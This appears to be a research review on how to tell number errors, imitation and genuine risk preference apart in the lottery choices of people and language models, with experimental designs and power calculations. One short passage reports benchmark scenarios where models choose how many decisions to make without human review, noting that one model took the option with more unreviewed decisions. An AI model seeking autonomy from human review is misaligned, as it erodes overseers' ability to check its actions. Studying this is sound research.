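Much of the evidence comes from versions of the experiment that made it clearer that there was no risk. In one, participants filled in the chances and prizes before each choice instead of at the end. In another, participants saw a red box with a reminder that the task involved no risk. The researchers also ran a version with 1,200 people that was closer to Oprea's. In that version, the lottery and the riskless copy looked identical, and only the payment rule differed. The table gives percentages, except for the common-ratio (CR) effects, which are in percentage points.

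| Version | Safe choices, with risk | CR effect, with risk | "Safe" choices, no risk | CR effect, no risk | Wrong choices, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances and prizes filled in at the end | 76 | 17 | 64 | 14 | 24 |
| Chances and prizes filled in before each choice | 74 | 15 | 55 | 6 | 11 |
| Reminder of no risk | 77 | 14 | 56 | 8 | 20 |
| Identical displays | 78 | 14 | 60 | 4 | 31 |
| Identical displays and reminder | 76 | 10 | 53 | 2 | 27 |

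Choices with real risk hardly changed, but the two tasks' results became less alike as the absence of risk was made clearer. With identical displays, the reminder reduced wrong choices only from 31% to 27%, but it removed most of their tilt towards the "safe" option. This suggests that the reminder worked mainly by correcting a misunderstanding rather than by making people calculate more carefully.

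The entries people made before choosing give more direct evidence. In 12% of the riskless tasks, they described at least one option as risky. In these cases, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time, and the common-ratio effect was 23 points. In the other 88%, they took the "safe" option 53% of the time, and the effect was 4 points.

People who understood that there was no risk rarely made calculation errors, and their errors didn't favour either option. But people sometimes chose the option that they had calculated to be worth less. They did so 9% of the time in an experiment with 375 people, partly because they were wary of options that required a calculation.

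This wariness can produce the same pattern as the common-ratio effect. In the riskless version of the first choice between $3,000 and $4,000, only the $4,000 option requires a calculation, while in the second choice both options do. Someone who doubts their arithmetic therefore has a reason to prefer the $3,000 option in the first choice but not in the second.

Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's claim that mistakes on the training questions reflect low effort. They argue that if so, people who made such mistakes should show stronger patterns in the risky choices too, but these people's patterns were slightly weaker. Oprea had found stronger patterns, perhaps because the two experiments used different response formats. Random answers create the fourfold pattern on Oprea's lists of amounts, but pull the share of safe choices towards 50% in Bernheim and colleagues' single choices.

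These results make Oprea's mirrors much weaker evidence that the usual patterns in people's lottery choices are mistakes, but they don't show that those choices are free of mistakes. Oprea cites research suggesting that problems are harder when they involve risk, so a person could value a mirror correctly and still misvalue the matching lottery. Bernheim and colleagues also used only lotteries with gains, so they didn't test the half of the fourfold pattern that involves losses.

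### Mirrors for language models

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) report what appears to be the only published mirror experiment on language models. They wanted to know whether models can stand in for people in economic research, and hoped that models might help settle the dispute over Oprea's results.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model valued lotteries and mirrors with gains or losses of $50, at 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each model answered every question ten times without a persona and ten times under each of three personas, which described it as "very bad at math", average at maths or a mathematical genius. This gave 15,200 answers.

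The models either showed the fourfold pattern for both a lottery and its mirror or valued both at expected value. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku gave answers far from expected value. The three more capable models mostly gave the expected value, but showed the pattern clearly when told that they were very bad at maths.

Horton and colleagues see this as suggestive support for Oprea, though they say that only data from people can settle the question. They think noise is an implausible explanation because it should have produced at least one trend in the wrong direction. But random answers don't scatter evenly around the expected value. A random amount between $0 and $50 averages $25, which is $22.50 above the expected value of a 5% chance of winning $50 and $22.50 below that of a 95% chance. For losses, the errors are reversed. If the models' random answers stayed between zero and the full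 prize or loss, noise would produce the same trends the researchers found. Averages over ten answers can't rule this out, but the spread of the individual answers might.

The persona results are weak evidence about the models' own arithmetic. GPT-4o usually gives the expected value, so it can do the calculation. When told that it is very bad at maths, it probably imitates such a person's answers, much as Qwen3-4B refused a good gamble when Tak and colleagues told it to be fearful. A model imitating errors about a 5% chance of $50 also has far more room to guess above $2.50 than below it. Horton and colleagues found no published work that links poor maths to the full fourfold pattern, and infer that the models learned the link from examples of human behaviour, but the limited range of plausible answers could be a simpler explanation for the pattern.

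The models may also have treated the mirror as a familiar lottery. Horton and colleagues consider this unlikely because the capable models mostly gave the expected value. But a risk-neutral model would give the expected value in either case, so those answers can't show whether it confused the two tasks. For the two weaker models, which showed the pattern in both tasks, confusion is as good an explanation as bad arithmetic. The researchers describe no check of whether the models identified the mirror as riskless.

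They also doubt that the models had memorised Oprea's experiment, because it became widely known only in 2024 and their own experiment used different probabilities and amounts. This is reasonable, though a draft, *Simplicity Equivalents* (Oprea, 2022), was available much earlier.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and no published study appears to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on mirrors. Mirrors would be most informative for newer models whose lottery choices still depart from expected value, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which made cautious choices in Mikaelson and colleagues' experiment even though the prompt stated the expected value.

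### Building a mirror for a current model

A mirror written for a language model should differ from its lottery only in the payment rule. Both prompts could describe 100 boxes, 83 of which contain 3,900 tokens each while the rest are empty. The lottery prompt would end with "One box will be opened at random, and you will receive what is inside", and the mirror prompt with "All the boxes will be opened, and you will receive the total divided by 100." These numbers are unlikely to match a published experiment, so the model probably can't repeat an answer it has seen. For the same reason, the prompts shouldn't use the word "mirror" or mention Oprea.

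The mirror pays 3,237 tokens. If the sure amount is 3,100 tokens in half of the trials and 3,370 in the other half, an error of a little over 4% in either direction will change a choice. This split also prevents random answers from looking like caution, because a model that answers at random will take the sure amount half the time, as a risk-neutral model would. People are wary of options that they can't value without a calculation, and models may be too, so writing 3,100 as "half of 6,200" in both prompts would make both options require one.

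The researcher also has to check whether the model can identify the mirror as riskless. One simple way is to ask whether two people who choose the same option could receive different amounts. The correct answer is yes for the lottery and no for the mirror, and neither requires arithmetic. Asking about both tasks would expose a model that always answers no. As with other comprehension checks, it is best to ask after the choice or in a separate conversation.

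If the model writes out its reasoning, any mention of luck or risk in a mirror trial is another warning sign. Bernheim and colleagues found references to risk in 43% of people's descriptions of the shortcuts they had used in riskless tasks, and in 29% when participants had seen the reminder. Running the model's mirror with and without a similar reminder would show how much confusion contributes to its errors. The lottery prompt should then have a reminder of similar length, saying that the payment depends on which box is opened.

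Even with matched wording, the mirror's payment rule includes the steps for calculating the lottery's expected value, which are to add up the amounts in the boxes and divide by 100. This advantage is hard to remove. A model that doesn't do the calculation for the lottery may do it for the mirror, and so appear more competent than it was when it faced the risk.

Suppose a model values the 80-box lottery from the main example at $2,700 and its mirror at $3,050, when the mirror's correct value is $3,200. If the model treats the mirror as riskless, $150 of the lottery's $500 shortfall also occurs without risk, and number errors are a likely cause. Caution may account for less than the remaining $350, because the mirror's payment rule states how to compute the sum, and the model may have made larger errors on the lottery without that instruction.

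## What remains in current models when number errors are unlikely

The leading models of 2026 read ordinary percentages correctly and rarely get a simple expected-value sum wrong, but some still refuse gambles that are worth more on average than the sure alternative. Most of the evidence comes from the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues, and most of it concerns this kind of caution. Caution doesn't violate expected utility by itself, as the square-root chooser shows. It is a violation only if no single utility function could produce all of the model's choices.

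### Caution that grows with the stakes

In the experiment with stakes from $10 to $10 million, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. The model compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts. The *risk premium* in the table is the gap between the expected value and the model's certainty equivalent, as a percentage of the expected value.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
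|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | under 4% either way | under 4% either way |

Because the prompts stated the expected values, the most likely remaining number error is a misread prize, especially when the numbers are long. Suppose a model drops a zero from the lower prize of the largest gamble and reads $5,000,000 as $500,000. It would value the gamble at 0.5 × $15,000,000 + 0.5 × $500,000 = $7,750,000, a premium of 22.5%, which is close to Sonnet 5's. But an error like this should make the premium jump once the numbers reach a certain length, and the measured premiums rose gradually. The two smaller models should also have had the most trouble with long numbers, yet their premiums hardly changed. Writing the prizes as "5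 million dollars" and "15 million dollars" would settle whether misread prizes explain the premiums, because the digits would be the same as in the $10 gamble.

Expected utility allows a premium that grows with the stakes. For example, a chooser who has $100,000 and whose utility is the square root of total wealth has a premium of practically zero for the $10 gamble, 3.2% when the expected value is $100,000, and 6.6% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's results look much like this. Sonnet 5's 10% premium at $10 is harder to explain this way, because a few dollars make almost no difference to someone with savings. However, the prompt didn't say how much money the model had.

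### What a certainty equivalent of 9.5 means

In the benchmark's 20-token gamble, a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie stops gambling when that amount rises from 9 to 10 tokens. Any switching point between those values fits the choices equally well, and the fitted curve puts it at the midpoint, 9.5. If the model gambles in a tie, the fitted switching point is about 10.5.

A result of 9.5 can therefore mean exact risk neutrality or slight caution. Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash as mildly risk-averse on gambles presented without a story, but this may be the same effect. When the prizes were zero and twice the expected value, both models' certainty equivalents were 47.5% of the larger prize, the same proportion as 9.5 out of 20.

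### Choosing for someone else

The benchmark also varied who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models treated at least one recipient differently, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. The table gives their certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
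| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |

The gamble was identical in all three columns, so a fixed error with its numbers can't explain the differences. Llama's results may only reflect how it breaks ties, since 10.44 and 9.58 are close to what a risk-neutral model would get if it chose the gamble in a tie when deciding for itself and the sure amount when deciding for a person. The shifts in Kimi, Opus and GLM are too large to be explained by ties.

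These shifts don't violate expected utility either. The model's task was to estimate the person's preferences, and people tend to be risk-averse, so a model that chooses cautiously for a person may be making a reasonable guess about what they want.

Giving the tokens a consequence made most models even more cautious. In some prompts, the tokens determined how many extra processor cores the recipient would get, or how strongly its later answers would be steered towards being helpful. When the recipient was a person, each token was worth $10. These consequences produced 20 reliable shifts, 18 of them towards the sure amount. When Opus 5 was the recipient, its certainty equivalent fell by about half a token with the processor cores and by a whole token with the steering, while GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent for itself didn't change.

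### When the amount is not what matters

Some of the benchmark's more realistic scenarios attached a serious consequence to the low result, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In three of these scenarios, models chose cautiously, and rewording the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 1% to 6% of the range of sure amounts. In three other scenarios, the low result was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Models were about as cautious there, but rewording moved their certainty equivalents by 15% to 24% of the range.

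Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that when a threshold is stated, the only defensible rule is never to risk crossing it. Without a threshold, the model has to decide each time whether to maximise the quantity or hold back. This explanation is plausible, although there are only six cases. In some scenarios, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity.

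Expected utility can easily produce caution near a threshold. If a bank fails when its reserves drop below 10 units, the difference between 9 and 11 units matters far more than the difference between 19 and 21. A researcher who calculates expected value in units will record a large risk premium, although the chooser may just be taking into account the harm a failure would do.

A model may also not want more of the quantity being offered. In one scenario, Opus 5 could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It calculated that the gamble averaged 45 but chose the 14, explaining that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. This choice counts as extreme risk aversion on the benchmark, but if the model meant what it wrote, the choice is very little evidence of its attitude to risk.

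### A pattern that one utility function can't explain

One set of results is hard to reconcile with expected utility. To get a baseline for the scenarios, Mikaelson and colleagues gave each model plain dollar gambles, some with prizes close together and some with prizes far apart. The table converts four of GLM-5.2's results into dollars.

| Equal chances of | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Position between the prizes |
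|---|---|---|---|
| $3.40 or $4.60 | $4 | $3.80 | 33% |
| $0 or $8 | $4 | $2.75 | 34% |
| $170 or $230 | $200 | $182 | 19% |
| $0 or $400 | $200 | $65 | 16% |

A smooth utility curve is almost straight over a short distance, so an expected-utility chooser should be nearly risk-neutral when the prizes are close together. With a curve of the form u(x) = x^ρ that matches GLM's answer in the second row, the first gamble is worth $3.98, but GLM valued it at $3.80. A curve with a sharp bend near $4 could fit both rows. But GLM was even more cautious about the narrow gamble near $200, so the curve would need another sharp bend there. If the curve bent all the way from $4 to $200 as sharply as it must to fit the first row, the last gamble would be worth less than $3, but GLM valued it at $65.

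Probability weighting and a fixed misreading of the probability can each explain the first two rows, but not all four. A chooser that gives the better prize a weight of one third instead of one half, or misreads 50% as 33%, values the first gamble at $3.80 and the second at $2.67. At the higher stakes, the weight would have to fall below one fifth. But the probability is 50% in every row, and neither a fixed misreading nor the weighting curve of prospect theory depends on the size of the prizes.

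Kimi K3 shows a weaker version of the pattern, with certainty equivalents about 40% of the way from the lower prize to the higher one at $4 and 34% at $200. Arithmetic errors may have contributed in the GLM family, but the analysis of written reasoning suggests that they contributed little even there. Something else in these models seems to make them more pessimistic as the amounts grow.

### A stable attitude or a new rule each time

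If this caution came from a stable attitude to risk, it should appear in similar gambles, but GLM-5.2's doesn't. It valued an even chance of $8 or nothing at 34% of the top prize, yet was risk-neutral when choosing for itself in a gamble between 20 tokens and nothing. Sonnet 5 was also risk-neutral with tokens, but had a 10% premium on a gamble between $5 and $15, which is less risky relative to its expected value. Fish and colleagues found that lottery scores didn't predict the riskiness of models' advice, which also suggests that models lack a stable attitude to risk.

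The models may instead choose a rule each time based on cues in the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick's written reasoning on the plain gambles fits this description. It included a statement that the prompt didn't specify the decision maker's attitude to risk, followed by an assumed attitude that changed with the stakes. When a scenario specified who was deciding and why, the model's choices were close to risk-neutral.

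Opus 5 could apply different rules to the same choice. A pension fund manager had to choose between a sure return of 5% a year for ten years and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. In one reply, the model chose the sure return because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. In another, it chose the gamble, partly because 5% a year would probably fall short of what the fund needed anyway.

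The second reply also contains a calculation error. It considered an investor with a risk-aversion coefficient of 10 (square-root utility has a coefficient of 0.5) and concluded that even this investor would find the gamble as good as a sure 5.9% a year. That figure is correct for a one-year investment. Over ten years, the fund would grow to 3.11 or 1.22 times its original size, and the correct figure is about 2.8% a year, well below the sure 5%. The error may have contributed to the choice. The count of miscalculations would also exclude it, because that count covered only choices of the option with the lower expected value. Elaborate reasoning gives a model more opportunities for such errors, so the low error rate on simple sums is only partly reassuring, even for leading models.

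### Copying what people do

A third possibility is that the models are imitating people, since their human-written training text includes many descriptions of how people gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues note that people in experiments with real money also become more cautious as the stakes rise, so the frontier models may be reproducing that pattern. The researchers also suggest that later training may have taught the models to be careful when a decision has serious consequences.

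Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy human behaviour that a prompt describes. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, have equal value, but that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery with equal chances of 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. The lottery always pays 10 units, so a sure 8 or 5 is worse, whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

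When the sure amount was 10 units, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the currency that people preferred but not in the other, compared with 17% when it was 5 units. The models copied less when copying meant giving up more money, but they didn't stop. The prompt influenced them about as much when it said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which is no evidence of a preference for Tenits, because anyone would rather have 12 units than 11.

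Another experiment described people who either disliked losses or sought gains, and the models' choices moved in the same direction. Whether the supposed study had 43 participants or 10,583 made no difference. The effect of cost was less clear here. GPT-4o copied people most when a bet offered a $6 gain against a $5 loss, so that refusing it gave up 50 cents on average. It copied them less when the gain and loss were equal and refusing cost nothing.

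In the last experiment, the models read scientific papers that presented loss aversion as a bias. After reading an abstract that reported people weighting losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily. Its figure was 1.09 without a paper and 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion. Qwen's answers changed much less. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying a bias despite a warning, but the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may just have been following instructions.

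Reports about people easily influenced two older models in these experiments, but that doesn't show that training on such reports made current models cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues added sentences in their stability tests, including the claim that most people choose the certain amount. Three of the four leading models hardly reacted to the added sentences, although the result for this claim could be among the extremes that the researchers discarded.

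### Questions of belief and questions of preference

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found a complicated relationship between capability and human-like choices among 12 models from 2024 and earlier. If imitation explains such choices, more capable models might be expected to make fewer of them. Each model answered 16 questions 100 times each. Ten were about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, and six were about preferences, including attitudes to risk and to waiting for money.

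More advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. More advanced models also answered questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 2 mostly gave human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Better handling of numbers could explain the trend on beliefs, because those questions have correct answers, but it doesn't explain the trend on preferences.

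One of the preference questions required only very easy sums. In the first version, the chooser has been given $1,000 and can either gain $500 for sure or take a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, it has been given $2,000 and can either lose $500 for sure or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so expected utility requires the same choice in each. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people do. Llama 3 70B was always consistent across the two versions.

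Bini and colleagues count the answers as rational only if the model takes the sure option both times. This correctly allows for risk aversion, but it classes a model that gambles both times as "other", even though that model is just as consistent. The question also requires the model to add the gift to the later gain or loss. Restating both versions as final amounts would show whether the three models had left out the gift or had counted it and still treated gains and losses differently.

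The trend doesn't extend to every preference. On the question about probability weighting, the four largest models never gave a human-like answer. GPT-4 was rational 92% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like. The trend also hasn't clearly continued, since many newer models are closer to risk-neutral than their predecessors.

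Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers to the three questions based on prospect theory. They told the models to be rational investors, gave them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and warned them to avoid the mistakes it described. Adding the summary and warning reduced rational answers by about 29 percentage points and increased human-like ones by about 20, compared with only telling the models to be rational. The content of the summary probably mattered, because another long addition, a four-step guide to calculating expected utility, had no comparable effect. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload instead. This result is better evidence of imitation than the experiment with scientific papers, because the models copied the described behaviour after being told to avoid it.

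### Changing the structure of a game

Copied answers may look sensible in a familiar problem but be inconsistent with each other when the problem changes. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* tested this with the St. Petersburg game. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

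At the higher of two temperature settings, the median model would pay only $10 to play. The study excluded models that failed to calculate the expected value, and 23 of the remaining 28 still made a finite bid when the prompt asked them to calculate it first, so an inability to do the calculation doesn't explain the low bids.

The researchers then ended the game after 20 tosses, with a prize of $2²⁰ if heads never came up. This made the expected value $21, with $20 from the tosses and $1 from the final prize. At the same temperature, they classed 26 of the 28 models as following the calculation, which usually meant bidding exactly $21.

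The limited game is worse than the original because it pays the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses and less if it doesn't. Yet at least half of the models had bid $10 or less for the original, so at least a dozen must have offered more for the worse game. No utility function can explain that, and neither can any form of probability weighting that respects dominance. The models seem to have bid the calculated value when it was a usable number and given a conventional answer when it was infinite.

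Asking the model at the start of the prompt to imagine being a human raised the number of human-like patterns across four variations of the game from 13 to 27 out of 112, at a temperature of zero. The conflict between the two bids doesn't depend on the comparison with people, which is approximate because the human patterns came from earlier research rather than from people who saw the same prompts.

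### Consistency from a single calculation

A model that always chose by expected value would pass most of these tests, but its consistency wouldn't show that it had a settled preference. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. When they chose the option with the higher expected value, GPT-4o ignored the details of the scenario in 35% of its replies and GPT-5.6 did so in 93%.

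In the scenario about decisions without human review, Gemini 3.8 Flash compared a sure 34 decisions per 100 with an average of 45 and took the gamble. It may want more autonomy, or it may have maximised whichever quantity the prompt stated. Stating the number of decisions that a human would review instead could help to distinguish these explanations. A model that wants autonomy should then prefer the lower average, while one that maximises the stated quantity should prefer the higher. Models don't maximise every number they are given, since most were also close to risk-neutral in a scenario about finishing a subway line, where fewer years are better. But delays are clearly bad, and it is less clear whether an AI system should want more autonomy.

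A reliable habit of calculating may be as useful as a preference for predicting a model's choices, at least when the model keeps to the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to it in the 20-token gamble, regardless of the wording or who received the tokens, but not when the stakes reached $10 million. It may have an attitude to risk that applies only when a lot is at stake, like the chooser in Bernheim and colleagues' example, or it may switch to a different rule when the prompt mentions a large sum of money.

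## Combining the controls in one experiment

No control can separate all the explanations on its own. For example, a riskless copy can't distinguish a misread probability from an incorrect sum, and a change of format can't show which format the model misread. Crossing the controls, so that every version of one appears with every version of the others, can separate more of these explanations.

### Twenty-four versions of each gamble

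The experiment offers a gamble against a sure amount and varies four features of the question.

| Feature | Versions | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Open one of the boxes, or open all of them and pay the average | Errors that occur without risk |
| Format | "5%", "1 in 20" or "1 full box for every 19 empty ones" | Misread notation |
| Average | Stated or left out | A missing or faulty calculation |
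| Order | Sure amount first or last | Position bias |

This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, each presented in a new conversation. Horton and colleagues note that a model has no information from earlier conversations unless the prompt includes it, so the same model can answer every version. A person who answered them all would soon notice what the researcher was changing.

In further conversations, the model sees the same options but answers a factual question instead of choosing. It restates the chance of the prize, converts it to another format, calculates the average payout, or says whether two people who chose the same option could receive different amounts. The researcher also repeats every prompt to measure how much the responses vary.

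Varying the sure amount between conversations makes it possible to find the certainty equivalent. If some answers are random and split evenly between the options, the switch from one option to the other becomes more gradual, but its midpoint doesn't move. Asking the model to name a price would take fewer conversations, but random answers could then look like a number error, as they may have in Oprea's experiment on people.

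### Three invented models

Ash, Birch and Cedar are invented models that all value a 5% chance of $100 at $12.70, the value the compression rule from the first section gives. The riskless copy always pays $5.

| Invented model | Lottery, "5%" | Copy, "5%" | Lottery, "1 in 20" | Copy, "1 in 20" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $12.70 | $12.70 | $12.70 | $12.70 |
| Birch | $12.70 | $5 | $12.70 | $5 |
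| Cedar | $12.70 | $12.70 | $5 | $5 |

Ash overvalues the copy as much as the lottery, which suggests a number error, provided Ash knows that the copy involves no risk. The factual questions may show which kind of error it is. If Ash converts 5% to "1 in 8", it has misread the number. If it answers "1 in 20" but calculates an average of $12.70, the error is in the calculation. Two correct answers would be less conclusive, because Ash may handle the number differently when it chooses.

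Birch values the copy correctly, so its $12.70 value for the lottery comes from something specific to risk. Birch may like long shots or imitate people who do. Or it may calculate the average only for the copy, whose payment rule spells out the steps. The versions that state the average can test this last possibility. If Birch still values the lottery at $12.70 after reading that the boxes contain $5 on average, failure to calculate the average isn't the reason.

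Cedar's answers depend on the format. Its two lottery values alone wouldn't show which format it mishandles, because Cedar might like long shots and misread "1 in 20" as a smaller chance. The copies show that it mishandles "5%", since their correct value is $5 whatever Cedar thinks of risk, and Cedar gets only the "5%" copy wrong. If Cedar had valued both copies at $5, it would probably be reading both formats correctly, and the wording would be changing its attitude to the gamble.

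### When errors and risk both contribute

Suppose a fourth invented model, Elm, values the lottery at $12.70 and the copy at $10.20. The lottery is worth $5 on average, so the excess is $7.70. Of this, $5.20 ($10.20 − $5) appears without risk, and the remaining $2.50 appears only with risk.

The subtraction assumes that the two effects add, so Elm would pay an extra $2.50 for the risk even if it made no number error. But the effects might multiply instead. Elm values the lottery at about 1.245 times the copy. If the same factor applied to the correct value of $5, Elm would value the lottery at $6.23, and risk would account for only $1.23 of the excess.

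Stating the average gives a rough test of whether the effects add or multiply. If it only removes the number error, Elm's value for the lottery should fall to $7.50 if the effects add and to $6.23 if they multiply. But seeing the average might also lead Elm to follow it, which would lower the value further. A result near $6.23 could therefore mean either that Elm followed the average or that the effects multiply.

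### What each explanation predicts

The next table assumes that a model has valued the lottery at $12.70 and recognises the copy as riskless. "Unchanged" means the value stays at $12.70. The last column lists the explanations that a test can't distinguish.

| Test | Misreading | Miscalculation | Noise | Imitation | Preference | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the riskless copy | Unchanged | Unchanged, or lower if the payment rule helps | No consistent change | $5 | $5 | Misreading and miscalculation; imitation and preference |
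| Replace "5%" with "1 in 20" | Often changes | May change | No consistent change | May change | Unchanged | Misreading, miscalculation and imitation |
| State the average | Falls towards $5 | Falls towards $5 | No consistent change | Unchanged, unless the number persuades | Unchanged, unless the number persuades | Misreading and miscalculation; imitation and preference |
| Swap the options | Unchanged | Unchanged | No consistent change | Unchanged | Unchanged | All except noise |
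| Ask for the chance separately | Often wrong | Correct | Mostly correct | Correct | Correct | All except misreading |
| Ask for the average separately | Wrong | Wrong | Mostly correct | Correct | Correct | Misreading and miscalculation; imitation and preference |
| Repeat the prompt | Unchanged | Unchanged | Answers scatter | Unchanged | Unchanged | All except noise |
| Use an unfamiliar gamble with an equally easy sum | Similar excess | Similar excess | No consistent change | Excess may shrink | Similar excess | Misreading, miscalculation and preference |

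Swapping the options reveals position bias, so that the researcher can average it out, but it does little to separate these five explanations. Only the question about the chance clearly separates misreading from miscalculation, but a model that can copy a number without using it may still pass.

Imitation and preference are the hardest pair to separate. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copied people less when copying cost more, but a model with a mild preference of its own would also follow it less as the cost rose. The best remaining evidence comes from gambles that the model is unlikely to have seen.

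### Gambles a model may remember

The choice between $3,000 and $4,000 is a good illustration but a poor test item, because textbooks and papers print it along with the usual human answers. A model could reproduce the common-ratio pattern from memory without comparing the options.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 21 models knew four published personality and values questionnaires. On average, the models filled in a missing keyword for 39% of the items, and GPT-5 did so for 79%. The models almost always knew which trait an item measured, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. That could be ordinary comprehension, since it is easy to guess what a question about being talkative measures. But GPT-5 could also choose its answers to reach a requested score, with an average error of about 0.1 points per item.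 A model that knows what a gamble tests may likewise be able to give the expected answer.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that studies using models to simulate people rarely check whether their prompts overlap with training data. It cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with human ones on new scenarios.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) uses a design that could help separate imitation from preference. It crosses textbook and newly invented versions of psychology experiments with prompts that do or don't name the experiment. One is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several actors give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant responds. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented the textbook version as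 a routine task, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment.

Bose also told the models that they valued group harmony. When the experiment was named as well, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook version but only 3.8% when the task was to match strings of invented symbols, which suggests that it was recalling the original experiment. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, so it was probably following something more general than the wording of the textbook task. As Bose acknowledges, naming the experiment may simply work as an instruction to conform.

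A researcher could add a small version of this test to the gambles by describing the task as a replication of a study of the common-ratio effect in some prompts but not in others. A real preference for certainty should appear in both sets of prompts, while a pattern that appears only when the prompt mentions the study is more likely to be imitation or obedience.

New wording alone may not be enough, because a model can still apply a general finding about people to a new story. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) made word-for-word recall unlikely by using original scenarios with three options instead of the usual two, along with a purely mathematical version of the decision, but this problem remains. Horton and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether GPT-4 had memorised a well-known question about price rises after a snowstorm. They translated the question into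 ten languages and wrote 20 variations, half of them designed to produce different answers. The main pattern remained, so it didn't depend on the original wording, but it could still reflect what the model had learned about political opinions.

The prize should also be large, since Fish and colleagues needed stakes of at least $1,000 to see differences between models. A real experiment might therefore use a 5% chance of $2,600. This gamble is less likely to appear in a published study than a 5% chance of $100, and its expected value of $130 is easy to calculate.

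### How many answers and how many gambles

Suppose a model takes the gamble 50% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

independent answers in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target.

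The answers have to be independent, and 390 repeats of one prompt are independent only as evidence about that prompt. They can show precisely how the model treats a 5% chance of $2,600, but not how it treats unlikely prizes in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty. Miller uses it to compare two models on the same questions, but it works equally well for one model that faces the same gambles in two conditions. The number of gambles needed is

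n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference across gambles, σ² is the random variance of single answers, summed over the two conditions, and K is the number of answers to each prompt. Increasing K reduces only the σ² term. Suppose the true difference has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across gambles (ω² = 0.04) and σ² = 0.45.

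| Answers to each prompt | Gambles needed | Total answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 103 | 515 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 32 | – |

With only ten gambles, the experiment couldn't reliably detect an average difference smaller than about 18 points, even with unlimited repeats. Repeats are still useful because sending a prompt again is often easier than writing another good gamble. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answered the same questions, random variation in their answers usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, comparing models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

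Fifty gambles in 24 versions, with 20 answers to each version, require 24,000 answers, even with only one sure amount per gamble. The design uses these answers efficiently because each one contributes to all four comparisons. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another takes more data, since detecting a 10-point difference between two effects requires four times as many answers as detecting a 10-point effect.

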